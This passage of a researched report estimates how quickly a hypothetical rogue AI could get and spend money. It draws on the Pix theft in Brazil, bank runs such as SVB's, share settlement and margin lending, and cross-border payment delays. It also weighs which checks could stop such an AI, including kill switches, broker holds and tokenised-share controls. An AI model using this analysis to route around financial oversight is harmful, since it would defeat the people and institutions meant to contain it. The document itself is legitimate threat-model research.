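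BMP Money Plus, a firm that provides banking services to other financial companies, lost the most of any victim that came forward. According to the police findings in Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025), R$541 million (about $97 million) left its reserve account in 166 Pix payments between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m. The payments averaged R$3.3 million each, with one made every 109 seconds on average. Two other institutions reported losses of R$104 million and R$49 million to the police. The total for all the victims is uncertain, and press estimates ranged from R$400 million to R$3 billion.

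The R$1,000 limit made no difference because the thieves weren't using customers' accounts. Apura explains that the central bank's instant settlement system does not screen payments for fraud, and relies on the sending institution to do that first. These payments appeared to come from the institutions themselves, so the system settled them.

BMP learned of the theft at 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank phoned a BMP executive to say that R$18 million had arrived from BMP's account. The executive then saw other unauthorised payments going out and contacted C&M at 5 a.m., but BMP's staff did not manage to stop the payments until about 7. The thieves had already been taking money for two hours before the call. If they took it at a steady rate, about R$330 million of the R$541 million left after the call.

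Some firms at the receiving end reacted sooner. The head of two crypto platforms said he noticed unusual purchases at 12:18 a.m., before the first payment left BMP, and tightened the platforms' checks. Another crypto provider blocked purchases and warned BMP. By July 4 the authorities had blocked R$270 million linked to the theft (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025), about half of BMP's loss. C&M said some money also came back through Pix's return mechanism.

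The human thieves spent months preparing and had help from an insider, so the case is poor evidence that an AI could get that kind of access, but better evidence about what happens once someone has it. Pix can settle a payment in seconds, so the five hours probably reflect the thieves' own pace. Software that sent all 166 payments at once could have finished long before 4 a.m., and the phone call would have come too late to save anything in BMP's account. Sending them all at once might also have triggered more alerts at the firms receiving the money, where much of it was stopped even at the slower pace.

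The central bank's response resembled Denton's "kill switch". It ordered C&M to cut financial institutions off from the systems C&M ran, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and this disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions. The order came too late for BMP and affected many firms that had nothing to do with the theft. When the central bank let C&M's clients use Pix again on July 3, it allowed transfers only from Monday to Friday, between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., when people would be awake to monitor them. By July 7 it had also suspended seven institutions on suspicion of receiving stolen money. One of them, Soffy, had taken in about $49 million in 69 payments.

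Permanent rules followed in October 2025, when Banco Central do Brasil (2025) set tougher penalties for Pix members. A firm with less than R$5 million in net assets now faces exclusion instead of suspension, and an excluded firm must wait 60 months to reapply, up from 12. Banks also gained more freedom to base a customer's Pix limit on that customer's own risk and behaviour.

A month earlier, after another large attack in August, the central bank had capped payments at R$15,000 for institutions that connect through companies like C&M, until they and their providers met new security requirements. Under that cap, the thieves would have needed about 36,000 payments to steal R$541 million, which would have taken 45 days at their pace of one every 109 seconds. Software could send the payments much faster, but BMP staff would probably notice 36,000 of them leaving in one night.

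## Bank runs as a measure of how fast money can leave

The thieves who used C&M Software's access to Pix took about $97 million from BMP in five hours. Far larger sums can leave a bank lawfully during a run, when many customers withdraw their deposits at once because they fear the bank will fail. The bank has to pay them as long as it can, so runs give some idea of how much money existing systems can move out of one bank in a day.

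### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets, and more than half of its deposits came from companies backed by venture capital. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures only the first $250,000 of a customer's deposits. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, the bank alarmed these customers by announcing that it had sold securities at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise new capital.

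The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and SVB ended the day roughly $958 million overdrawn, according to Hewlett (2023), who testified to a Senate committee on behalf of California's bank regulator. That evening and the next morning, SVB told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion in further withdrawals on March 10. It had too little cash or collateral to cover them, so the regulator closed the bank that morning.

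Over the two days, customers tried to withdraw more than $142 billion and received about 30% of it. SVB ran out of money before it could pay the remaining $100 billion or so. The payment system could probably have carried that amount, which is only about 2% of what Fedwire now carries on an average day.

SVB might have lasted longer if it could have borrowed as fast as its customers withdrew. On March 9, it tried to send securities to the Federal Reserve as collateral for a loan. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* describes how SVB's chief executive asked another bank, BNY Mellon, for more time to make the transfer. BNY Mellon entered the transfers, but the Federal Reserve needed a test trade first and did not extend its 4 p.m. Pacific deadline, so SVB got no money that day. These institutional delays held up the rescue, although such delays are supposed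 to slow down whoever is taking money out.

An FDIC staff study found that wires carried 87% of SVB's $89.9 billion net loss of deposits, according to PCBB's *What the FDIC's New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026). Since SVB had paid out only $42 billion on the day before it closed, much of this total must have left after the FDIC reopened the bank and the government guaranteed every deposit. Many large customers evidently preferred to keep their money elsewhere despite the guarantee.

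### Runs before and after SVB

The figures below come from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), except the daily averages, which are calculated from those figures. Continental Illinois's loss is a share of all its funding, while the other banks' losses are shares of their deposits.

| Bank | Start of run | Insured deposits | Withdrawn | Business days | Average per business day |
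|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| SVB | March 9, 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature | March 10, 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic | March 10, 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 | 6% to 11% |

SVB lost deposits about 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because regulators closed SVB after its first day of heavy withdrawals, while Washington Mutual's average includes quieter days. First Republic is a better comparison because it stayed open until May. It lost 14% of its deposits on the first day and 23% on the next business day. Its two-day loss was more than three times the share that Washington Mutual lost in twelve days.

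Deposit insurance explains much of the remaining gap. Only 26% of Washington Mutual's deposits were uninsured. If every dollar it lost came from that 26%, it was losing about 3% of its uninsured deposits a day, against 27% at SVB. Counting only uninsured deposits lowers the ratio of SVB's daily loss rate to Washington Mutual's from 30 to about 8.

A run doesn't need many payments, either. Signature's customers took out $18.6 billion in only about 1,600 withdrawals, which averaged $11.6 million each.

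### Tracing the runs in payment data

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, looked for runs at banks that did not fail. They used confidential Federal Reserve records that show the time, amount, sending bank and receiving bank of every Fedwire payment. For each bank on each day, they calculated

z = (n − μ) / σ

where n is the money the bank received minus the money it sent, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that figure over the year to February 2023. They counted a score below −5 between March 9 and March 14 as a run. A bank that usually receives $10 million a day more than it sends, with a standard deviation of $50 million, would cross that line with a net outflow of more than $240 million.

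Payments at small banks are too erratic for this method, so the study covers only the 663 banks that sent at least 30 Fedwire payments a day. It leaves out payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks, because an emergency loan arriving on the same day could hide a run. It also excludes any bank that had a daily score below −5 in the previous year, when fewer than 0.2% of daily scores were that low.

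They found runs at 22 banks, five on Friday, March 10, and 19 on Monday, March 13, including two that had runs on both days. Some lost 10% of their assets in a day. The dollar value of these banks' outgoing payments more than tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%, which suggests a few large depositors were responsible. Payments through the Federal Reserve's ACH service, which households are more likely to use, barely changed.

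Fedwire records do not identify customers, so Cipriani and colleagues used payment sizes to infer who was withdrawing. The FDIC (2026) had transaction records from SVB, Signature and First Republic, so it could see this directly. Fully insured depositors generally stayed, Banking Dive reported, while 74% of the largest depositors ran at SVB, 65% at Signature and 74% at First Republic. The threshold for being among the largest was $49 million at SVB but only $6 million at First Republic.

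### Phones, social media and speed

Many accounts of the 2023 runs blame banking apps and social media. The Federal Reserve's review says that social media appears to have fuelled the run on SVB, along with a close network of investors and technology companies that withdrew money together.

Kelly and Rose (2025), in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, disagree. They point out that apps and social media mainly affect ordinary households, while institutions withdrew most of the money by wire, as they have been able to do for decades. They estimate that new technology can make a run faster by a couple of days at most, but the fastest runs of 2023 were faster than earlier ones by at least several days. Jonathan Rose also wrote the St. Louis Fed's comparison, where he notes that by 1977 banks could connect to the Federal Reserve's computers and wire money in a few minutes. When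 Continental Illinois collapsed in 1984, its lobby was calm while large numbers of withdrawal orders arrived in its wire room.

Some evidence does suggest that digital banking made it easier for depositors to leave. *Bank Branch Density and Bank Runs*, by Benmelech, Yang and Zator, found that banks with few branches relative to their deposits lost more uninsured money in 2023. But a bank that serves venture capital funds doesn't need many branches, so the pattern may partly reflect these banks' customers.

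Phone banking therefore seems to explain little of the speed. Faster communication is harder to dismiss as a cause, because Rose's own essay describes SVB's depositors coordinating through smartphones and social media. Public news mattered too. Cipriani and colleagues found that 18 of their 22 banks had publicly traded shares, and that Friday's outflows came mostly after the FDIC announced SVB's failure.

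In 1984, Continental's corporate customers took seven business days to remove 30% of its funding, although they could send a wire in minutes. SVB's customers removed nearly as large a share in one day. Because wires were already that fast in Continental's run, most of the time saved must have come from customers deciding sooner and more of them deciding at once. Deciding can take longer than paying in a run, unlike in the 100-hour project in the first section, so an AI could save a lot of time by deciding faster.

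### What an AI could copy

The depositors who ran in 2023 owned the money, had already passed their banks' identity checks and had somewhere to send it. Cipriani and colleagues found that on the Friday, payments from the affected banks to the largest banks rose more than sixfold, while payments to banks with under $100 billion in assets rose by about 90%. They suggest that institutions with existing accounts at the largest banks could move their money at once, while others may have needed time to open an account.

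An AI agent managing a company's cash would start with the same advantages as the depositors in the 2023 runs, including an account history and an account at a second bank. It could also watch the news all night and send the company's $50 million to the second bank as soon as Fedwire opened. An AI that had just obtained an account under a false name would have neither the history nor the second account, so the 2023 runs are very weak evidence of how fast it could move money.

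Runs also combine the payments of many account holders. Signature paid out $18.6 billion in a day, but it might not have let one customer send that much without asking questions. A customer emptying an account during a panic also has an obvious explanation, which it would lack on an ordinary day.

A bank run measures only how fast money can leave a bank. Most of the depositors were moving money to safer banks, not buying anything, and the money usually stayed in their own names, where a court could still find it.

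### AI agents that manage deposits

Customers may soon let AI agents decide where to keep their cash. The economist Simon Johnson told a congressional hearing that once AI spots a weak bank, deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could make stressed markets more volatile.

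Johnson is probably right about the decisions, but the payments could take longer. Moving Signature's $18.6 billion would take at least 1,860 instant payments at the current cap of $10 million each. FedNow could easily handle that number of payments, but their value is about six times what it carried on an average day in the second quarter of 2026. The bank would also need the money on hand, and SVB could find only about $41 billion in a day. If all of SVB's customers had used AI agents, they might have drained that money by early morning without withdrawing much more in total.

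Whether AI agents would run at all depends partly on how they work. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI investors choosing whether to keep their money in a mutual fund. One group learned from rewards by trial and error, a method called Q-learning. These agents all left, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving. During training, agents that stayed sometimes lost everything, while leaving always paid a little, so they learned to leave.

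The other group consisted of large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never left a strong fund. When the fund was in middling health, so that leaving made sense only if others left too, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about one another, and some left while others stayed. This slightly eases the worry that customers using the same model would all run together. But when each model also received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their guesses became more alike and they took the same action. Real agents would have such information from news reports or their owners' dealings with the bank.

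Anand and colleagues say that their framework can extend to bank runs, but their simulation only tests whether agents choose to leave and doesn't include a payment system that could slow them down. A small company is also more likely to use a language model than a Q-learning agent to manage its cash, so the Q-learning result may matter more for trading firms than for banks' ordinary customers.

AI agents could drain a bank even if no depositors panicked. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* predicts that agents will keep moving customers' cash to whichever bank pays the most interest, first in Europe and the UK, where instant payments are cheap and switching banks is relatively easy. This would affect insured deposits, most of which did not leave banks in 2023. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026), 43.3% of deposits in US commercial banks were uninsured at the end of 2025,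 so insured deposits made up more than half.

A faster run would not necessarily destroy a healthy bank. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) examined 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934 and found that runs typically caused failure only where the bank was already weak. In 2023, nearly all of the 22 banks in the payment data survived, mainly by borrowing, and about three-quarters of the banks with runs held more cash a week later than before. But they had at least a few hours to arrange the loans. If AI agents withdrew the same money in ten minutes, a sound bank could miss its payments before its collateral reached the Federal Reserve.

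## From market gains to spendable cash

The depositors in the 2023 bank runs already had their money in a bank. An AI that made its money by trading, as Karnofsky imagines, would first have to turn its investments into bank deposits. If it bought 10,000 shares at $100 each and the price rose to $120, it would be $200,000 richer on paper. To spend that gain on servers, it would have to sell the shares, wait for the buyer's money, and get its broker to send that money to a bank.

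### One sale, from Friday to Tuesday

Suppose the AI agent sells all 10,000 shares for $1.2 million at 2 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. The exchange finds a buyer almost at once, which fixes the price, but neither the shares nor the money moves. Both must first pass through subsidiaries of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which handle nearly all American share trades.

The first subsidiary, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), clears the trade. DTCC explains that NSCC guarantees the trade will be completed even if one side defaults, and combines each broker's purchases and sales into a single position. The second, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), records who holds the shares and transfers them on settlement day. The afternoon deadlines below come from DTCC's *NSCC Schedule of Trade Processing*, and the last three rows show typical practice at brokers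 and banks.

| Eastern Time | What happens | What the seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 2 p.m. | The exchange matches the sale | Usually buy other securities |
| Saturday and Sunday | Nothing settles | The same |
| Monday, 3:45 p.m. | Brokers see their final balances | The same |
| Monday, 4:30 p.m. | Settlement ends and the seller's broker has the money | The same, until the broker updates the account |
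| Monday evening or Tuesday morning | The broker makes the proceeds available to withdraw | Ask for a wire or ACH payment |
| Tuesday | A wire reaches the seller's bank | Pay a supplier |
| Wednesday | An ACH payment reaches the seller's bank | Pay a supplier |

If the wire arrives at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the seller has waited 92 hours. The same sale made on a Monday would take 44 hours. A broker that offered instant payments could eliminate the final overnight wait.

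When the United States moved to T+1, Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that people who sold shares on Monday would get their money on Tuesday (SEC (2024)). The money reaches the broker on Tuesday, but it may not reach the seller's bank until Wednesday.

The brokerage app will probably show the $1.2 million on Friday afternoon, but the seller is only owed that money until Monday. The seller can normally use the amount owed to buy other shares, so an AI that traded for three months would have to wait for the money only once, at the end. It could also allow for the delay by selling a few days before a bill was due.

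### Why settlement still takes a day

American share trades took five business days to settle until the SEC set a limit of three in 1993. It cut the limit to two days in 2017 and to one on May 28, 2024. The one-day limit also covers bonds, exchange-traded funds and some mutual funds, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*.

The SEC made the change mainly to reduce risk. Before a trade settles, the price may change and one side may go bust, so NSCC makes brokers deposit money to cover possible losses. In January 2021, when small investors drove up the share price of the video-game retailer GameStop, these deposits rose so sharply that some brokers stopped customers from buying the shares. A shorter wait lowers the risk, so smaller deposits are needed. DTCC reported that after the change, the average size of the NSCC fund that holds these deposits fell from $12.8 billion to $9.8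 billion, while the share of trades that failed to settle on time stayed about the same.

Faster settlement is already technically possible. In 2021, when the standard was still two days, DTCC said its existing systems could settle trades on the same day, and that DTC already handled more than a million same-day transactions daily. A buyer and seller can agree to same-day settlement if NSCC receives the trade by 11:30 a.m. An AI with a willing buyer could therefore avoid the overnight wait, but an ordinary sale on an exchange settles on the standard cycle.

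Most brokers prefer to wait because netting reduces the cash they need. DTCC (2021) found that it cuts the value of payments by 98% on an average day, so $100 billion of trades needs only about $2 billion in payments. More than 1.3 million transactions a day end in about 70 transfers through the Federal Reserve. If every trade settled immediately, brokers would have to pay for each purchase in full before money from later sales came in. The SEC (2022) listed preserving netting and the possible need to fund trades in advance among the issues raised by same-day settlement.

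### Europe's move in 2027

Most European share trades still take two business days to settle, so a Friday sale in Paris settles on Tuesday. The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to one-day settlement (T+1) on October 11, 2027, after which the same sale would settle on Monday.

The EU changed its law in October 2025, and firms have made reasonable progress since then. In PostTrade 360's *T+1 readiness survey*, which had 2,284 respondents, 83% of firms said they were actively preparing, up from 77% in the previous survey. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, nevertheless found in its *Statement on T+1 preparations* (2026) that progress was uneven between countries and firms. The first regulatory deadline is December 7, 2026, when new rules take effect on how quickly investment firms and their brokers must agree the details of a trade.

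In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to be ready to test their systems for one-day settlement by the end of 2026 and says it may act against any that miss the 2027 deadline (FCA's *About T+1 settlement*). The TRADE's *UK confirms October 2027 alignment with EU and Switzerland for T+1 transition* put the share of UK trades already settling in one day at about 5%.

An AI selling European shares would save one business day each time it took money out of the market.

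### Night trading and tokenised shares

Several American exchanges planned to start trading 23 hours a day on weekdays, beginning at 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026). They planned to close from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. Monday through Thursday, and from 8 p.m. Friday to 9 p.m. Sunday.

Longer trading hours let an AI react to news at 3 a.m., but they don't make settlement any earlier. DTCC's schedule counts trades from 8 p.m. onwards towards the next trading day, so someone who sells at 9 p.m. on Sunday gets paid on Tuesday afternoon, just like someone who sells at lunchtime on Monday. The wait from sale to settlement ranges from about 20 hours for a sale just before 8 p.m. on a Monday to more than 91 hours for one at 9 p.m. on a Thursday, which counts as a Friday trade and settles after the weekend.

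Tokenised shares could change this more. Asset Servicing Times' *DTCC launches tokenisation service* reported that in October 2026 DTC launched a service that represents shares as tokens on a blockchain. Firms can transfer these tokens to one another at any time, including Sundays. But DTCC's *SEC No-Action Letter & DTC Tokenization Service FAQ*, written before the launch, said that DTC would not process payments for the tokens. It also said that a firm would have to convert a token back into an ordinary holding to use it in DTC's end-of-day settlement. The buyer therefore needs another way to pay.

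A seller of tokenised shares could receive cash within moments if the buyer has the money available. DTCC says tokenised trades can move securities and cash simultaneously, and about 40 firms took part in a day of live trades in July 2026 that included share sales (DTCC's *Live Production Trades*). Finding the money may be harder than moving the shares, because tokenised markets still need funds for settlement when banks are closed (PYMNTS's *Jackson Hole and G20 Map a Future of 24/7 Payments and AI*, 2026).

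This faster system would do little to help an AI escape supervision, because DTC keeps central control over it. Under the terms in the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request* (2025), only DTC's member firms can register wallets, and the tokens can move only between registered wallets. DTC can track the tokens in near real time and can transfer them itself to correct errors or wrongdoing.

### Spending before the sale settles

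An investor can often get cash without selling shares by taking a margin loan, which is a loan from the broker secured by the shares. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T generally lets brokers lend up to half the value of listed shares, so an AI agent with $1.2 million of shares could borrow $600,000. If the account was already approved for margin borrowing, the broker could wire the money on Friday afternoon. The AI could sell the shares the following week and repay the loan from the proceeds.

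T+1 is therefore a weak barrier for an established customer who needs less than half of what the shares are worth. The loan does carry a risk, however. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires the investor's own stake to remain at least 25% of the shares' value. If the loan is L, the shares must be worth at least

L / (1 − 0.25)

For a $600,000 loan against 10,000 shares, the shares must be worth at least $800,000, or $80 each. If the price fell from $120 to below $80, the broker would demand more money and could usually sell the shares without waiting for a reply.

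Brokers often set stricter limits than FINRA's for volatile shares and for accounts made up mostly of them. Some refused to lend anything against GameStop shares in January 2021. An AI that got rich quickly might well have done so through a few volatile investments, which are the hardest to borrow against. A new customer may not get a margin account, because brokers ask about income and experience before approving one.

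Brokers also hold withdrawals for reasons unrelated to settlement. Many let customers invest an ACH deposit immediately but won't let them withdraw it for several business days, in case the deposit bounces. An AI that deposited $50,000 on Monday and doubled it by Tuesday might have to wait until the following week to withdraw the original $50,000. Brokers may also pause a withdrawal to a newly added bank account while they check that the customer requested it.

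Regulation T also restricts customers without a margin account who sell shares before paying for them. Their broker must generally require full payment in advance for the next 90 days. The AI could still trade during that time, but only with settled cash.

The longest holds protect vulnerable customers. If a broker reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, FINRA's rules allow it to hold a withdrawal for 15 business days, and for up to 55 if it investigates and reports the case to the authorities. An AI that emptied a retired person's account could face this hold if someone at the broker became suspicious. A company that regularly sends its trading profits to the same bank account would face few of these delays.

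### How long a large position takes to sell

Selling $1.2 million of a popular share takes moments, but a very large holding can take days to sell even if settlement is instant. If the seller offers far more shares than people want at the current price, the price falls. Traders therefore limit themselves to a fraction of each day's trading:

days to sell = position / (daily volume × share of volume)

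Suppose an AI holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and investors trade $2 billion of those shares a day. If the AI's sales can make up 10% of that trading without moving the price much, it can sell $200 million a day and needs five days to sell its whole holding.

| Position | Daily volume | Share of volume | Time to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 billion | 10% | 0.05 days, or about 20 minutes of a normal trading day |
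| $1 billion | $2 billion | 10% | 5 days |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 25% | 2 days |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10% | 100 days |

Settlement adds little to these times because earlier trades settle while the selling continues. An AI that sold from Monday to Friday would have its first $200 million at the broker on Tuesday and its last the following Monday, so it could start paying suppliers nearly a week before it had all the money.

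Spreading the money across many companies would help much more than faster settlement. If the AI held $20 million in each of 50 companies, all with $2 billion of daily volume, it could sell everything in a tenth of a day by making up 10% of the trading in each. Night trading would help very little. Overnight trades made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). At that rate, a share with $2 billion of daily volume would trade about $16 million overnight, and the AI could sell $1.6 million of it at the same 10% share.

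The 10% figure is a judgment about price, so a seller in a hurry can ignore it. In March 2021, when the investment firm Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for money, in one day the banks sold roughly $20 billion of shares linked to its bets. Shares in two of the affected companies, ViacomCBS and Discovery, each fell about 27% that day. An AI that took the same loss on $1 billion of shares would have $730 million in its brokerage account by the next business day. A thief who had paid nothing for the shares might accept that loss, even though a patient trader would not.

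## Why payments across borders still take hours or days

An AI agent that had sold its shares and moved the proceeds to an American bank could wire money to an American supplier the same day, but a foreign supplier might not get the money until the following week. The agent's bank and the foreign supplier's bank usually don't hold accounts at the same central bank, so they can't settle there and use correspondent banks instead.

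### A payment through two correspondent banks

Suppose an American company's AI agent orders $200,000 of server parts from a supplier in Asia. The company uses a small local bank, which has an account at a large bank in New York. The supplier's bank has an account at a large bank in Singapore, which has an account at the New York bank.

The local bank deducts $200,000 from the company's account. The New York bank deducts the same sum from the local bank's account and adds it to the Singapore bank's. The Singapore bank then credits the supplier's bank, which converts the dollars into local currency and credits the supplier. The banks tell one another about these changes over Swift, a messaging network that doesn't hold any of the money.

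In the invented timetable below, the supplier is 13 hours ahead of New York, and its bank is open from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays.

| New York time | Supplier's time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | Friday, 4 a.m. | The company's bank sends the payment |
| Thursday, 3:10 p.m. | Friday, 4:10 a.m. | The payment reaches the supplier's bank, which is closed |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | Friday, 9 a.m. | The bank opens and asks the supplier for an invoice and the reason for the payment |
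| Friday, 4 a.m. | Friday, 5 p.m. | The supplier replies just as the bank closes for the weekend |
| Sunday, 10 p.m. | Monday, 11 a.m. | The bank approves the documents, converts the dollars and credits the supplier |

The supplier waits 79 hours, although the payment passed through both correspondent banks in ten minutes. If the supplier had given its bank the documents in advance, it might have had the money by 9:30 a.m. on Friday, five and a half hours after the company's bank sent it. An AI could ask the supplier to do this when it placed the order, but it couldn't make the bank open earlier.

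Swift's *Spotlight on speed* (2024) reported that 86% of payments went directly from the sender's bank to the recipient's or through a single intermediary. Extra intermediaries add little time. Nilsson, Bouther and colleagues (2022) found in *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* that intermediaries handled 78% of payments in under five minutes, while recipients' banks handled only 33% that quickly.

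Correspondent banks may matter more because they can block payments than because they delay them. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the network as highly concentrated, and the number of active correspondents fell by about 30% in the decade to 2022. Over 60% of wholesale payments pass through at least one intermediary. A few large banks can therefore refuse many payments, so Denton's "kill switch" could also work abroad.

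### The wait at the recipient's bank

About 75% of payments on Swift's network reach the recipient's bank within ten minutes, according to Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026). But around 80% of the total time passes after the payment reaches that bank, in what Swift calls the "last mile". In Swift's 2024 figures, 90% of payments reached the recipient's bank within an hour, but only 43% reached the recipient's account in that time.

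Swift has an interest in showing that its network isn't to blame. Nilsson and colleagues, most of whom worked for central banks or the CPMI, found the same pattern, though they also used Swift's data. They studied about 20 million payments from September and October 2020. The median payment took 1 hour and 38 minutes, but the average was 8 hours and 36 minutes because a minority took very long. The median was under 15 minutes for payments to North America and over 22 hours for payments to North Africa and to southern and central Asia.

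These times leave out nights, weekends and holidays at the recipient's bank. By this measure, the 79-hour payment above would count as about ten hours. Swift's data also start when the sending bank releases the payment, so they exclude any time that bank spent reviewing it beforehand.

Swift's *Spotlight on speed* (2025) ranks rules about reporting a payment's purpose first among the causes of delay in the last leg. Few countries accept the sender's explanation, so the recipient usually has to give one. Banks often hold the money until then because they worry that the recipient won't reply once it is in the account.

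Currency controls can also delay a payment, because the bank may need official approval before it credits money from abroad, which can take one or two days. DiCaprio, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Capital Controls Slow Cross-Border Payments in the Last Mile?*, compared 176 countries between 2020 and 2022 using an index of capital controls, which are restrictions on money entering or leaving a country. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with an extra four to eight hours at the recipient's bank. They don't claim that the controls caused all of this delay. Countries with strict controls also tend to be poorer and have banks with shorter hours, which makes the causes hard to separate.

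DiCaprio and colleagues estimate that payments wait an average of about 31 hours at the recipient's bank, far longer than Nilsson's figure for the entire payment. Their average includes nights and weekends, and it gives a small country with slow banks as much weight as the United States. It is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical payment takes, though it does show that payments to less common destinations can be slow.

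Opening hours rank third among the causes of delay. A bank may credit customers only in overnight batches, or close before a payment arrives from another time zone. Nilsson and colleagues found that payments travelling from east to west were nearly 30 minutes faster on average than those going the other way, probably because fewer arrived at night. The Cleveland Fed (2026) expects longer operating hours for American payment systems to increase the overlap with foreign markets. For example, opening Fedwire on Sundays would help with payments to countries where Sunday is a working day.

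Swift ranks manual work last among the causes of delay. If an address is missing or a name is in the wrong format, an employee may have to correct it. Software usually finishes screening for sanctions and money laundering in seconds or minutes, but a small share of payments need investigation and can take much longer.

Currency conversion seems to add little delay when a correspondent bank does it. Nilsson and colleagues found no clear link between these conversions and payment speed, but they couldn't see conversions by the recipient's own bank, where currency controls would have the most effect. They also found no link between a payment's size and its speed, so an AI might send $5 million abroad as quickly as $5,000, except where larger sums need official approval or extra paperwork.

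How long the checks take depends heavily on who is paying whom. DiCaprio and colleagues say they can take minutes for a familiar customer's regular payment with complete documents, and several days when information is missing. For an AI running the accounts of an established importer, the checks would often take minutes. An AI paying a new supplier through a new company would probably wait longer, and part of that wait would depend on how soon the supplier's staff answered their bank.

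### The G20 targets

The G20, a group of large economies, set targets in 2021 for faster international payments. By the end of 2027, 75% of these payments should reach the recipient within an hour of the sender's instruction, and the rest within one business day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 jurisdictions, tracks progress toward the targets.

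The FSB published its latest report on November 16, 2026. In a statement, FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), it said that further progress would depend on action in each jurisdiction and on cooperation with private firms. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026) gives these figures from the report's annex:

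| Type of payment | What the FSB counts | Within an hour, 2023 | Within an hour, 2026 | Within a business day, 2023 | Within a business day, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale ($100,000 or more) | Payments | 53.8% | 57% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Retail (under $100,000) | Services | 34.2% | 32.9% | 74% | 59.8% |
| Remittances (such as migrants' payments home) | Services | 52.6% | 60% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

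None of the three is close to its target. The wholesale share rose 3.2 percentage points in three years and needs to rise another 18. Even at the past year's pace of 2.4 points, that would take more than seven years. The FSB says Swift credits the improvement to better payment systems, less manual work, and a new standard message format that banks adopted in November 2025.

The retail figures are weaker evidence because they count services by the delivery times providers quote before a payment, rather than by how long payments took. The set of providers also changes from year to year. In the FSB's *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025), the one-hour share had risen to 35.4%, mainly because the sample had changed. The latest fall may partly have the same cause. Still, the share of services quoted at one business day or less fell by 14 points, which gives little reason to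 think that ordinary customers' payments are getting faster.

The wholesale figures also differ widely by region. In North America, 74.2% of incoming payments reached the recipient within an hour, compared with 28.8% in Asia-Pacific and 26% in Africa. The 2025 report put Latin America at 42.7% and the Middle East at 32.3%. Most of the slower payments still arrived fairly soon, and in Asia-Pacific 84.6% arrived within a day in 2025.

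If an AI rented servers from an American company, its payment would go to the region where payments arrive fastest. If it bought equipment from Asia, the payment would more often not arrive until the next day, but the equipment would probably take much longer than that to arrive.

### Links between national instant systems

Swift says that faster payment networks alone won't solve the problem, because payments still go through the same checks at the receiving end. *Cross-border payment technologies* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), instead says the "most binding constraint" is payment systems' limited ability to work together. The two claims partly concern different payments, since Swift carries mostly corporate and financial traffic, while the BIS paper focuses especially on remittances and small payments.

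Singapore and Thailand linked their instant payment systems in 2021, and the results suggest that such links speed up small payments. A customer in one country can pay someone in the other using a mobile number, and the transfer takes minutes. According to the FSB's 2025 report, other ways of sending money between the two countries take about one to two hours, and sometimes up to three working days.

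People made just over 870,000 transfers through the link in 2024, but each customer can send only about $750 a day. At that limit, an AI using one account would need more than three and a half years to move $1 million, so the link is much more practical for paying a freelancer in Bangkok than for a large purchase such as a factory.

Connecting countries in pairs becomes laborious as the number grows. For n countries, it takes

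n(n − 1) / 2

links, so five countries need 10 and 20 countries need 190. If each country connects to a shared hub instead, 20 countries need only 20 connections. The BIS designed such a hub, called Project Nexus, and handed it to the central banks of India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. They have set up a company to run it and plan to open it in 2027. The European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks are observers and may join later.

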